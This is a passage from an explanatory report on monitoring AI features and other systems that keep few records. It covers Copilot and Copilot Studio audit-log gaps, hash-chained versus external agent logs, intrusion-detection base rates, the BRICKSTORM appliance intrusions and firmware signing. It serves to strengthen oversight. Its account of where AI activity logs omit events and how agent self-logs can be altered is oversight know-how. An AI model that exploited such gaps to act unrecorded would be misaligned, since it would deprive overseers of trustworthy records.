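messages in a million. The share of wanted mail that it handles correctly has slipped only from 99.95% to 99.85%, which is easy to overlook on a chart, but the number of lost messages has tripled.

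If users report 5% of lost messages, an increase in losses from 500 to about 1,500 raises the number of reports from 25 to about 75. Sparse reports can therefore reveal a change even when they badly understate the number of errors, provided somebody tracks them over time and the reporting rate stays the same. But a news story about missing mail could raise the reporting rate by sending people to their spam folders, and reports would then increase without any new fault.

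Drift is also hard to diagnose from outside. In the 2020 experiment, Gmail marked a growing share of Republican mail as spam as the election approached, and for both parties the share tended to be higher in weeks when the party sent more mail. Google might have retrained the filter, the campaigns might have changed their messages, or more recipients might have complained. An auditor who tested only in July would have reported a smaller gap than one who tested in late October.

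Retraining replaces outdated patterns, but it can also entrench old mistakes. TSPA describes a feedback loop in which a model's decisions become part of its next training data. If a filter wrongly hides a sender's mail, few recipients see it and correct the error, so the next version is trained on data with almost no corrections. To break the loop, a provider needs to have hidden mail checked even when users don't look for it, for instance by asking randomly chosen users to sort a few messages from their spam folders.

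## Cases of missing logs in AI products

Asking users to sort a few hidden messages can show that a filter has gone wrong, but finding out why usually requires a log of what the system did. Companies that buy AI products mostly depend on the supplier to write that log. In the summer of 2025, outsiders found that two of Microsoft's AI products were leaving some events out of their logs.

### Files missing from the Copilot log

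Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software that can answer questions using a company's own files. Each exchange should leave an entry in the customer's audit log, which investigators use to determine who did what. According to Microsoft's documentation, the entry includes the user, the time, the application and any files Copilot used to answer.

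On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed that some of those files were missing from the log. He found the flaw by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft rated it "important", the level below "critical", and told him the full fix would arrive on 17 August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (TonyRedmond, 2025), a forum post from later that week, confirms that the entries now included the files.

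The problem was at least a year old. heise's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

### Whether Microsoft should have told customers

Korman asked when the flaw would get a CVE number, which would identify it in a public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft replied that it would not get one, because the fix would reach customers automatically. But Microsoft had promised in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to issue CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. When Korman pointed this out, Microsoft answered that this flaw was only "important". On 14 August it told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw to customers.

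Korman accepts that the second answer fits Microsoft's policy, but he disagrees with the policy. Under the catalogue's rules, which Microsoft quoted in 2024, a supplier should publish a flaw that could cause significant harm or that requires "action or risk assessment" by someone else. Korman argues that an incomplete log requires such an assessment, for example by a company that relies on the log to comply with US health privacy law.

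Microsoft reasonably argues that some customers don't want to spend time on notices about flaws they can do nothing about. For most cloud flaws the fix ends the matter, but fixing a logging flaw improves only future entries, and the old ones stay incomplete. A customer who doesn't know this may take the lack of an entry as proof that nobody read a file. Korman therefore has the better argument, at least for customers who might use the log in an investigation or a lawsuit.

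Customers also could not easily have found the gap themselves. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* suggested reviewing recent logs, but a log entry that lists no files can also come from a question that needed none.

### Administrative changes missing from Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents, which are assistants that can carry out tasks. Microsoft's documentation promised that the audit log would record administrative changes to these agents by default. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change that the log omitted from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025:

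- changes to an agent's sign-in requirements
- changes to the settings for recording its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, came across the missing log entries during other research. Its researchers then created an agent, made several changes of types that Microsoft listed as logged, waited 24 hours and compared the log with the list. Microsoft again rated the flaw "important" and restored all four missing types of entry by 5 October.

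In November the researchers repeated the test and found that two of the four were missing again. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 Datadog still saw the entries only some of the time. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. One successful test after a repair is therefore weak evidence that a log will stay complete.

Pistachio and Datadog both sell security products and benefit from the publicity. But Microsoft changed both of its own products in response, so the original gaps were almost certainly real.

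### Whether smaller features fare worse

Both failures occurred in prominent products with large corporate customers, who have lawyers and security staff to read the logs. Logging might be worse in less prominent features, since fewer people would notice a gap.

According to Microsoft's 2024 notice *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions*, the field for files was empty in every log entry for Copilot's meeting feature until an update that March. This is some evidence that narrower features have thinner logs, although Microsoft itself announced the change.

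The inference is still unproven, because a lack of reports can mean that a feature has no faults or that nobody has looked. Suppose that a logging fault is as likely as not in each of two features, and that anyone who tests a faulty log has a 2% chance of noticing. If 200 people test the prominent feature and five test the minor one, the chance that nobody notices an existing fault is

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02 and 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

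If no reports appear, the probability of a fault falls from 50% to about 2% in the prominent feature, but only to about 47% in the minor one. The lack of reports is therefore good evidence that the prominent feature has no fault, but almost no evidence that the minor one has none.

Public databases of AI incidents compiled from news articles would also miss any fault that no journalist covers. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, an entry in one such database, draws on news articles from August 2025, a year after Bargury's talk.

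There are also reasons to expect fewer missing logs from small features. A spelling corrector opens no company files, so there are fewer events its log could miss. Some small features also share their logging with a larger product. Microsoft lists nearly 40 places where Copilot runs, including the tools that write directly into a Word document or an Outlook message, and they all use the same kind of log entry. Shared logging can spread a fault to many features, but it also lets a small feature benefit from fixes made after someone tests a larger one.

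GitHub Copilot, a programming tool, includes an embedded feature that completes lines of code, a chat assistant and agents that do longer tasks. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025) explains that on business plans GitHub did not keep the text of completions or of chats in the programmer's editor. It kept text from most other uses for 28 days, and the coding agent's logs for the life of the account. Because editor chats were treated the same way as completions, this suggests that retention depended on where people used the tool rather than on how small the feature was.

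Customers have since gained a fuller record of the agents. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced that customers could collect prompts, responses and the agents' use of other software, including from sessions in an editor, but did not mention code completions.

### Who should write the log

When a person opens a document in SharePoint, Microsoft's file store, the log records an ordinary file-access event. If Copilot reads the document for them, the log records a Copilot interaction instead, according to Pistachio. Korman considers this correct because the user did not open the file directly, but it means the log can miss the access if the Copilot entry omits the file.

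A company can avoid missing log entries by having the system that holds the data write them. A file store has to handle every request for a file, so it can write the entry before releasing the file and refuse the request if the write fails. An AI component that logs its own work has no such checkpoint. It can produce a good answer even if the log entry fails, and the user has no reason to complain. With the safer design, however, a fault in the logging system would stop people from working.

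Korman's concern about accuracy has a solution too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that logs often don't distinguish an agent's request from one the user made directly. It proposes that the agent present a credential naming both itself and the person it works for. The checkpoint in front of the data would then copy both names into the log.

Some suppliers instead protect the AI component's own log against tampering, often with a hash chain. Each entry *e* receives a code *h* that the software calculates from the entry and the code before it:

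*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *H* is a function whose result changes unpredictably when its input changes. Editing an old entry changes its code and all later codes, which anyone with an independent copy of a later code can detect. But if an event was never logged, every code is still correct.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The hash chain's failure fits the mathematics, because a hash chain can only protect what somebody has put into it. The researchers chose these faults, so the result doesn't indicate how often real logs fail.

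The EU AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems but, according to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, does not specify who has to write the records. American guidance is moving towards separating the logs from the systems they record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity centre at NIST has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

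The data store's log also has gaps. It can show that an assistant read a file, but not what the person asked or why the assistant chose that file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends that agent developers record inputs, outputs and the reasons for decisions, and that the organisations deploying agents protect those logs. Organisations that keep both logs can also compare them. If a file store records 1,000 reads by an assistant but the assistant's log shows only 970, they can investigate the other 30.

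Logs of data access are of little use for monitoring many embedded features. The priority ranking in the imagined mail service reads every message, so its access log would look the same whether it put a hospital's letters first or last. As an equivalent safeguard, the mail software that displays the list could record the order it receives. That record would still be available if the ranking model's own logging failed, though it would not explain the order.

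### Features that run on a phone or laptop

The model that corrects words on a phone keyboard may run entirely on the phone. The provider then receives nothing to log unless it designs the phone to send a report. Many designers avoid sending the text because people type passwords, medical questions and messages to others. A provider that never receives the text cannot leak it, read it or hand it over to a court.

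Complete logs carry risks too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that they can contain personal data and a full account of the task, which makes them attractive to thieves. TonyRedmond welcomed the fuller Copilot entries but noted that a lawyer defending a company in court might have to produce the files listed in them.

The case of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic assistant that can work with files on a user's computer, shows that the amount of central logging is partly a commercial choice. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* says the university kept it disabled mainly because Anthropic's audit logs and compliance tools did not cover it, and the conversation history existed only on the user's computer. Anthropic later announced central records of Cowork sessions for enterprise customers in *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. Local sessions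 still leave a history on the user's computer that administrators cannot centrally manage or delete, according to Anthropic's *Cowork for Team and Enterprise plans*.

A university can refuse to turn on an AI assistant until the provider supplies a log. It is less likely to reject a laptop because the spelling corrector keeps no log, so providers of small features probably face less pressure to supply one.

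### What a provider can count without keeping text

Microsoft's log entries for Copilot identify each message by a number instead of including its text, which customers can store separately with restrictions on who may read it. *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026) explains that an investigator may therefore see the user, the time and the files but no prompt.

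Counts reveal even less. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics* include how many code completions programmers saw and accepted in each programming language. If acceptance in one language halves after an update, the provider has a reason to investigate, even without any code to read. Such counts are not automatically anonymous, however, because GitHub also supplies reports on individual employees.

Google tests its phone keyboard, Gboard, in a similar way. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a trial of a new language model for correcting and predicting words, with 3.5 million devices in each group. The researchers compared typing speed and how often people changed the keyboard's suggestions, and found no meaningful difference from the existing model. A trial of that size is strong evidence that some small features are monitored. But two averages would not show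 whether the new model had become worse at one community's surnames, for example.

Providers can protect such totals with differential privacy, which means adding random noise so that no individual's data has much effect on the result. Formally, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one person, and any set *S* of possible results, the method *M* must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

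A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy but requires more noise. Suppose each phone reports once whether its owner undid a correction that day. With *ε* = 0.1, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/0.1, or about 14 phones. This noise hardly matters in a total of 200,000, but among 40 speakers of a rare language, an increase from 8 phones to 20 could easily be noise. Repeating the count every day would help, but each repetition reveals a little more about the people in it. Small groups, which an overall average already hides, are therefore also the hardest to monitor privately.

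Some questions can be answered only from the text itself, such as whether suggestions favour one side of a political issue. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system in which devices send data to a sealed part of a server's processor. Language models help analyse the data there, and the provider sees only differentially private totals. A provider could adapt this system to count one-sided suggestions in private mail without letting reviewers read any of it. The reviewers could not then check the model's labels against the real messages, so they would have to estimate its error rate on other text.

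A provider can avoid the problem by keeping two kinds of sample. It can keep all the results of fixed tests, such as those that use neutral openings to measure an autocomplete's bias. It can also store recent suggestions on the phone for a few days and let the owner attach them to a complaint. These samples will still miss any fault that the test designers didn't anticipate and phone owners don't notice.

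## What intrusion detection shows about unwatched devices

Computer security teams have spent decades looking for trouble that nobody anticipated, often on machines that keep few records. Their main method is intrusion detection, which means examining computer and network records for signs of a break-in. Much of what they have learned is about false alarms and unmonitored devices, problems that also arise with embedded features.

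### Known signs and unusual behaviour

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the field's two main strategies. One, signature detection, flags whatever matches a list of undesirable behaviour drawn up in advance. It finds known attacks quickly, but the list needs constant updating. In the most ambitious test at the time, the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply for attacks that were new to them.

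Anomaly detection models what is normal for a user or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch a new kind of attack, or an employee who misuses legitimate access. But unusual behaviour is often harmless, as when an accountant works past midnight before a tax deadline. Harmful behaviour can also look normal. If a ranking feature has placed one hospital's letters too low since launch, a detector trained on data from that period will treat the fault as normal.

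Providers of embedded features can use both strategies. A filter that blocks sexually explicit search suggestions works much like a signature. An alarm that goes off when programmers suddenly accept half as many code completions is a form of anomaly detection.

### Ten real alarms among ten thousand false ones

Imagine a network with 10 million events a day, of which 10 are harmful. The base rate, which is the share of all events that are in fact harmful, is one in a million. A detector flags 99% of the harmful events. Its false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that it flags, is 0.1%. On an average day it produces

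10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

The detector classifies 99.9% of events correctly, but only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, checking one day's alarms takes more than 830 hours, or the work of over 100 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

Axelsson's argument rests on Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that an event is harmful (*H*) once the alarm has gone off (*A*):

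P(*H* | *A*) = P(*H*) × P(*A* | *H*) / [P(*H*) × P(*A* | *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*A* | not *H*)]

The first term under the line counts true alarms and the second counts false ones. Nearly every event is harmless, so the second term swamps the first unless the false alarm rate is about as small as the base rate. For half the alarms to be real, the two terms must be equal, which requires a false alarm rate of

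9.9 / 9,999,990 ≈ 0.00000099

That is about one in a million, a thousand times lower than the rate of the detector in the example. Improving the detector's detection rate would hardly help, because if it caught every harmful event, it would raise 10 true alarms a day instead of 9.9 and still raise 10,000 false ones.

Axelsson considered a smaller case, in which a few dozen computers write a million log records a day and there are two intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion shows up in ten records, and treated every ten records as one event. If a detector finds 70% of intrusions and has a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 58% of its alarms are real. At a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, even a detector that finds every intrusion raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

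Axelsson acknowledged that his number of intrusions was a guess. When he compared his requirement with published tests, the anomaly detectors had false alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to meeting it. Those tests are more than 25 years old. Detectors have improved since then, but they also have far more records to examine. Axelsson expected this because faster computers produce more records, while the number of intrusions doesn't necessarily grow as fast.

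He also worried about how false alarms affect the people who answer them. He found no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device whose alarms were wrong half the time. False alarms waste analysts' time, and an analyst who has dismissed 500 of them may dismiss a real one too.

A day without alarms is also hard to interpret. An unplugged detector raises no alarms, and in the example it would still count as correct on 9,999,990 of the 10 million events. A provider that reports 99.9999% accuracy on rare faults may therefore have a detector that finds none of them.

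One remedy is to run a second check on whatever the first one flags. If the second check flags 90% of the harmful events that reach it and 1% of the harmless ones, it would reduce the day's alarms to about 9 real ones and 100 false ones. A third check of the same quality would leave 8 real alarms and one false one. This works only if the checks make different mistakes. All three may flag a harmless company-wide software update, for example.

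False alarms are easier to manage when a fault repeats. If an update makes a ranking misplace a hospital's letters, it misplaces most of them, so the provider can compare groups of senders instead of judging messages one at a time. Suppose an update harms two of 1,000 groups, and a test with a 5% false alarm rate finds both. The provider gets 2 real alarms and about 50 false ones. Most are still false, but a small team can investigate about 52 groups.

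### Why anomaly detection disappoints in practice

Ten years after Axelsson's article, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few organisations used the many machine-learning anomaly detectors that researchers had published. They attributed this to several features of intrusion detection.

A poor recommendation does little harm to an online shop, but a false alarm about an intrusion takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Machine learning is also better at recognising things similar to what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter can learn from many examples of both spam and wanted mail, whereas an anomaly detector typically learns only what is normal and has to treat everything else as suspect.

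Harmless network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that "normal" is hard to define. Detectors are also hard to evaluate. Real traffic contains private data, so researchers had few public datasets to test on, and the popular ones were old and partly artificial.

Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what its operator needs to know. The detector reports that some activity is unusual, and the operator has to work out whether it is harmful.

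Some of these difficulties are smaller for embedded features. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time in both settings, but a missed fault in a ranking is usually less serious than a missed intrusion. Users also supply examples of both good and bad results when they correct a spam filter or reject a suggestion. But the semantic gap is at least as wide. If writers accept 4% fewer suggestions after an update, the suggestions may have become worse, or people may be writing about different things because of a holiday.

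Sommer and Paxson thought that anomaly detection could work if its designers kept the task narrow and knew what kind of attack they were looking for. Security firms still recommend it. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's security consulting firm. He advises organisations to flag departures from normal behaviour because intruders change their tools too quickly for fixed signatures to be enough. His examples are fairly narrow, such as unauthorised access to devices at the edge of a network, which fits Sommer and Paxson's advice from 2010.

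### Five stages multiplied together

Even an excellent detector is useless if the records never reach it. The chance that an organisation notices a fault is the product of five conditional probabilities, one for each stage of monitoring:

P(noticed) = P(listed) × P(logged | listed) × P(kept | logged) × P(flagged | kept) × P(examined | flagged)

The vertical bar means "given", and each probability also assumes success at every earlier stage. P(logged | listed), for example, is the chance that a log records the fault if the feature is already on the inventory. With illustrative figures for the five stages, the result is

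0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.15

The organisation would notice only about 15% of faults, even though every stage works at least half the time and the detector catches 90% of the faults that reach it. The table shows the effect of making one stage perfect and leaving the others unchanged.

| Stage | Illustrative chance of success | Faults noticed if this stage never failed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is on the inventory | 0.6 | 25% |
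| A log records the fault | 0.5 | 30% |
| The log still exists when someone needs it | 0.8 | 19% |
| A detector or a complaint flags the fault | 0.9 | 17% |
| A person examines it | 0.7 | 22% |

A better detector would help little here. Raising its success rate from 0.9 to 0.99 would be a large technical achievement, cutting missed faults from one in ten to one in a hundred, but the organisation would still notice only 17% of faults overall. Raising the inventory figure from 0.6 to 0.9 instead would bring the total to 23%.

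The 23% is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the features newly added to the inventory are as likely to have logs as the features already on it, and a feature that everyone had forgotten is less likely to have one. If the chance of a log is only 0.2 for the newcomers, the total becomes

(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2) × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.18

This is still slightly better than the result of improving the detector.

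Improving one stage can also make another worse. Suppose the organisation raises its detection rate to 0.99 by making the detector more sensitive, but the additional false alarms weary staff, as Axelsson worried, and the share of real alarms they examine falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The organisation would notice about 12% of faults, fewer than before it spent the money.

A second route to discovery can help more than either improvement. If some unrelated source, such as the records of another system, has a 20% chance of revealing a fault, the combined chance is

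1 − (1 − 0.15) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.32

A mediocre second route therefore doubles the total, as long as it doesn't tend to fail in the same cases as the first.

No public data exist to replace these figures for embedded features, and the best investment would change if the figures were different. For example, a company with a complete inventory and a detector that misses half of all faults should improve the detector.

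### A year inside devices that nobody watched

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025 at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. They are a well-documented example of what happens when several stages are weak at once. Google attributes the break-ins to groups it suspects of links to China. The intruders installed a program called BRICKSTORM, which let them keep coming back.

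They installed it on appliances, closed devices such as firewalls or storage boxes on which the owner usually cannot install security software. Large organisations generally protect their ordinary computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity and raises alarms, but the appliances in these cases did not support EDR. According to Yoder and colleagues, organisations often keep poor inventories of their appliances, don't have their security teams monitor them and leave them out of central logs.

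The average dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and their discovery, was 393 days. In many cases the dwell time was longer than the victim kept its logs, so the investigators could not establish how the intruders got in.

If an organisation keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder after 393 days, it has records of only the last 23% of the intrusion. Keeping logs for six months, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would cover less than half of it, and keeping them for a year would still miss the first four weeks.

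Missing logs continue to cause problems after an intruder has gone. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) points out that an organisation that cannot establish what an intruder took may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending those from important network devices to central storage. This is easier to justify for a firewall's administrative logs than for logs from a feature that reads private mail.

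### How unusual 393 days is

Across all of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. The BRICKSTORM figure of 393 days is an average, so it can't be compared directly with that median. A few very long intrusions can greatly raise an average without changing the median. For example, five intrusions lasting 5, 10, 14, 100 and 1,836 days have a median of 14 days and an average of 393.

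A fairer comparison uses medians for both groups. The median for espionage cases in 2025 was 122 days, almost nine times the general median. Spies have a reason to stay hidden, while criminals who lock a company's files have to reveal themselves to demand a ransom.

The lack of EDR explains only part of the long stays. The BRICKSTORM intruders were skilled and patient, and might have lasted a long time on better-protected machines. North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers under false identities also stayed a median of 122 days, and they did not need an unwatched appliance because their employers had given them accounts.

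Mandiant attributes the rise in median dwell time from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases, so it does not necessarily mean that organisations became worse at detection. The share of intrusions that victims discovered themselves rose in the same year, from 43% to 52%. The median also excludes intrusions that are never found, so a successful search for old ones raises it.

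### Listing the devices and what they should do

Yoder and colleagues put an inventory ahead of every search for intruders, and suggest building it in three steps.

1. Start with the kinds of appliance that nearly every organisation has, such as firewalls, video-conferencing systems, door-badge systems and file storage.
2. Ask other departments which specialised devices they use that the security team is unlikely to know about.
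3. Search the network for devices that nobody mentioned, such as a machine that should have been retired or one left over from a supplier's sales trial.

In the third step, the security team scans for every active address on the network and removes those that already appear in its EDR reports. Whatever remains is either an appliance or an ordinary computer that should have EDR but doesn't. This method can find devices that nobody remembers, whereas the federal AI inventories that staff compiled by asking one another were weak because they relied on memory.

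The next task is to write down what each device should do. An appliance's management address, which administrators use to control it, should normally contact the internet only to download updates and send crash reports to the manufacturer. Yoder and colleagues advise treating a connection to anyone else as very suspicious. Appliances should also rarely log in to Windows computers, though there are legitimate exceptions, such as a remote-access device that checks user accounts.

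A short list of expected behaviour eases the base-rate problem because it applies to few events. If 50 appliances each make 200 internet connections a day from their management addresses, the same 0.1% false alarm rate as before produces 10 false alarms a day instead of 10,000. The list also narrows the semantic gap, because an analyst has a clearer idea of where to look after reading "this firewall contacted an address that does not belong to its manufacturer" than after reading "this traffic is unusual".

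Mandiant also recommends two checks on the logs themselves. Organisations should regularly test whether important systems produce the expected log entries, much as Datadog's researchers did with Copilot Studio, and set an alarm for when a log stops unexpectedly.

An alarm of that kind works badly for a device that rarely logs anything. If entries arrive at random at an average of *λ* an hour, the chance of seeing none for *t* hours is

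P(no entries) = *e*^(−*λt*)

A device that averages two entries an hour has about a six-in-a-million chance of being silent for six hours, so a silence that long is a reliable sign that something has changed. If the device averages only one entry a day, the chance is 78%, and an alarm after six silent hours would be meaningless. The usual solution is to have the device send a short entry at fixed times even when it has nothing to report.

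### Watching a silent device through its neighbours

Some appliances cannot produce useful logs, but they exchange data with systems that can. Yoder and colleagues recommend searching those systems' logs.

| What the security team wants to know | Where it can look |
|---|---|
| Which internet addresses the appliance contacted | The firewall's connection log, and the log of the service that looks up internet names |
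| Which office computers it logged in to | Those computers' security logs and EDR records |
| Which mailboxes an application opened | The mail service's audit log |
| What software was on the appliance months ago | Old backups |

In several BRICKSTORM cases, investigators found the program in backups of a system after it had gone from the system itself. Backups preserve a record of the past that the device doesn't keep, though they aren't intended as logs. Investigators can also use a little-known Windows log of which accounts and devices have connected to a server. It often goes back much further than the ordinary event logs, so it may still cover a period for which those have expired.

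Records kept by neighbouring systems offer a second route to discovery, like the one that doubled the total in the five-stage example. They still depend on the inventory, because an analyst who doesn't know an appliance's address can't pick out its connections in the firewall's log. They also cover only what passes between the appliance and other systems, so they miss anything that happens entirely inside it. Similarly, a file store can log each document an AI assistant opens, but not what happens inside the assistant.

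### A US order to list and replace old devices

The US government now requires inventories of some of these devices. On 5 February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian federal agencies, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02. It concerns edge devices, which CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines as technology that sits at a network's boundary and can be reached from outside, such as firewalls and routers. An edge device becomes unsupported when its manufacturer stops looking for and fixing flaws in its software.

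Cybersecurity Dive sets out the deadlines, which run for two years.

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Replace outdated software on edge devices with a supported version, unless this would harm an essential function |
| May 2026 | Tell CISA which devices on its list of unsupported models they use |
| February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then, and report every edge device that will lose support within the next year |
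| August 2027 | Remove all remaining unsupported edge devices |
| February 2028 | Have a process for tracking devices that are losing support, and retire them before support ends |

By early December 2026, only the first two deadlines had passed, and there appears to be no public count of how many agencies met them. Outsiders can't easily estimate the number because CISA's list of unsupported devices is not public, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*.

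Results from similar orders are discouraging. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than three-quarters of civilian agencies missed the deadline set by a different CISA directive, on cloud security. The inspector general who found this noted that CISA cannot force agencies to comply. When reporters asked about enforcing the new directive, CISA official Nick Andersen played down the agency's ability to "go wave a big stick".

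Agencies have also struggled to list their devices when they had more time. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) examined a separate OMB requirement for inventories of networked devices, including those in building maintenance systems and laboratories. The first inventories were due in September 2024. Two years later, 15 of 22 agencies had one, 11 were keeping theirs up to date and 10 had recorded all the required information about each device. Seven had done all three. Agencies blamed technical difficulties, a lack of resources and competing priorities.

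These figures count agencies, so they can't replace the illustrative 0.6 in the five-stage calculation. They don't show how many devices an agency knows about, since it may have an inventory that misses half of them or know them well without one. But the figures suggest that a legal duty to keep an inventory is not enough to produce a complete one, even for physical objects that someone can find by scanning a network.

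The new directive would also not have prevented every BRICKSTORM intrusion. In at least one case the intruders exploited a flaw that had no fix yet, and even a fully supported device can have such a flaw. Replacing old devices removes some of the easiest targets, but the directive's deadlines concern support and replacement, so a new firewall that nobody monitors can meet all of them.

### Where the comparison with AI features fails

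An appliance becomes harmful when an intruder controls it, whereas an AI model can do harm in normal operation. A compromised firewall eventually does something a firewall shouldn't, such as contacting an unknown server. A ranking model that puts a hospital's letters last makes the same connections as before, so neither a list of expected connections nor the access logs of neighbouring systems would reveal the fault.

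Harmful behaviour is also harder to define for a model than for an intruder. People rarely disagree that a break-in is a problem, but they may well disagree about whether an autocomplete that favours one side in 55% of its suggestions is faulty. A provider that counts only explicit or abusive suggestions as harmful will measure a far lower base rate than one that also counts one-sided suggestions, even from the same log.

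Dwell time has no exact equivalent either. An intrusion begins on a particular day, even if nobody can establish which, but a spam filter that becomes less accurate as mail changes has no such starting date. An engineer investigating the decline needs records from when the filter still worked well. If the decline has taken two years, logs that go back one year will cover only a period when the filter was already faulty.

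In other respects AI faults are easier to find than intrusions. Mandiant describes skilled intruders destroying evidence, whereas a ranking's errors aren't deliberately hidden. An engineer can also run a model on the same input a thousand times and study the results, which a security team can't do with a break-in. Spam filters are a partial exception, because spammers adapt to them.

The lessons about inventories and retention therefore carry over better than those about spotting suspicious behaviour. To find any kind of fault in a ranking, a company has to know that the ranking exists and keep some record of its results. But there may be no evidence of tampering, which is what security teams mostly look for. Even a check of exactly which software a device is running would find nothing wrong, because the faulty ranking is the version the provider meant to install.

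## How firmware security checks components that keep few logs

Firmware is software that is stored in a hardware component and runs beneath or before the operating system. Like many embedded features, it often comes from a supplier the user has never heard of, and it keeps few records. Engineers check it mostly by examining the firmware itself instead of relying on records of what it did. Their main method is to check exactly which software a device is running.

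### Why firmware is hard to watch

A laptop contains many small computers besides its main processor. The camera, trackpad, Wi-Fi adapter and storage drive each run their own firmware, and so do some fans and power supplies. The public draft of *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) puts the number of programmable chips in one system at tens or even hundreds.

The best-known firmware is boot firmware, which starts the machine and then hands control to the operating system. On modern computers it follows a standard called UEFI. Security software such as endpoint detection and response (EDR) runs inside the operating system, so it starts only after the boot firmware has done most of its work. According to *Peacock* (Gorelik, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026), there is no robust monitoring of what the firmware does before then, apart from checks on who signed the code. Corrupted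 firmware also survives a reinstall of the operating system because it sits on a separate chip.

Responsibility for firmware is spread across several companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Assessment of the Critical Supply* (2022) describes a chain in which chip designers publish a reference design, specialist firms turn it into a product, and factories and computer brands adapt it. A brand that outsources the work may know little about its supplier's security, and it can be unclear who must guarantee the firmware or supply updates. Some components get no updates. NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) notes that device owners may rarely or never update their firmware.

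### Unsigned firmware in cameras and trackpads

Manufacturers usually protect firmware with digital signatures. The manufacturer signs each version with a secret key, and the component checks the signature with the matching public key before accepting it. If anyone alters the firmware after signing, the check fails.

In *Perilous Peripherals* (2020), the security company Eclypsium reported finding components that skipped this check: a trackpad in a Lenovo laptop, a camera in an HP laptop, a Wi-Fi adapter in a Dell laptop, a type of USB hub and a network adapter common in servers. Lenovo replied that its supplier could not fix the current trackpads. HP said it was working on an update and would sign the firmware of future cameras.

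The replies about the Wi-Fi adapter were less helpful. Qualcomm, which supplied the chip, said software on the main processor should check the firmware, and that it had no plans to add a check to the chip. Microsoft said the device's maker was responsible for checking it. Each company had a reason to expect another to check the firmware. Similarly, a customer and a supplier can each assume the other is monitoring an AI feature.

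Eclypsium sells firmware security products and examined only a few models. Its findings show that large brands sold components without the check, but not how common this was.

Two years later, the Department of Commerce called firmware a "single point of failure" and said manufacturers and users had often overlooked its security. It cited a Microsoft-commissioned survey of more than 1,000 corporate security professionals, in which 21% of decision-makers said their firmware data went unmonitored. The true share could be higher, since some managers may wrongly believe someone monitors the firmware. The department also cited a fivefold rise in reported flaws over four years, though some of that rise may come from researchers looking harder.

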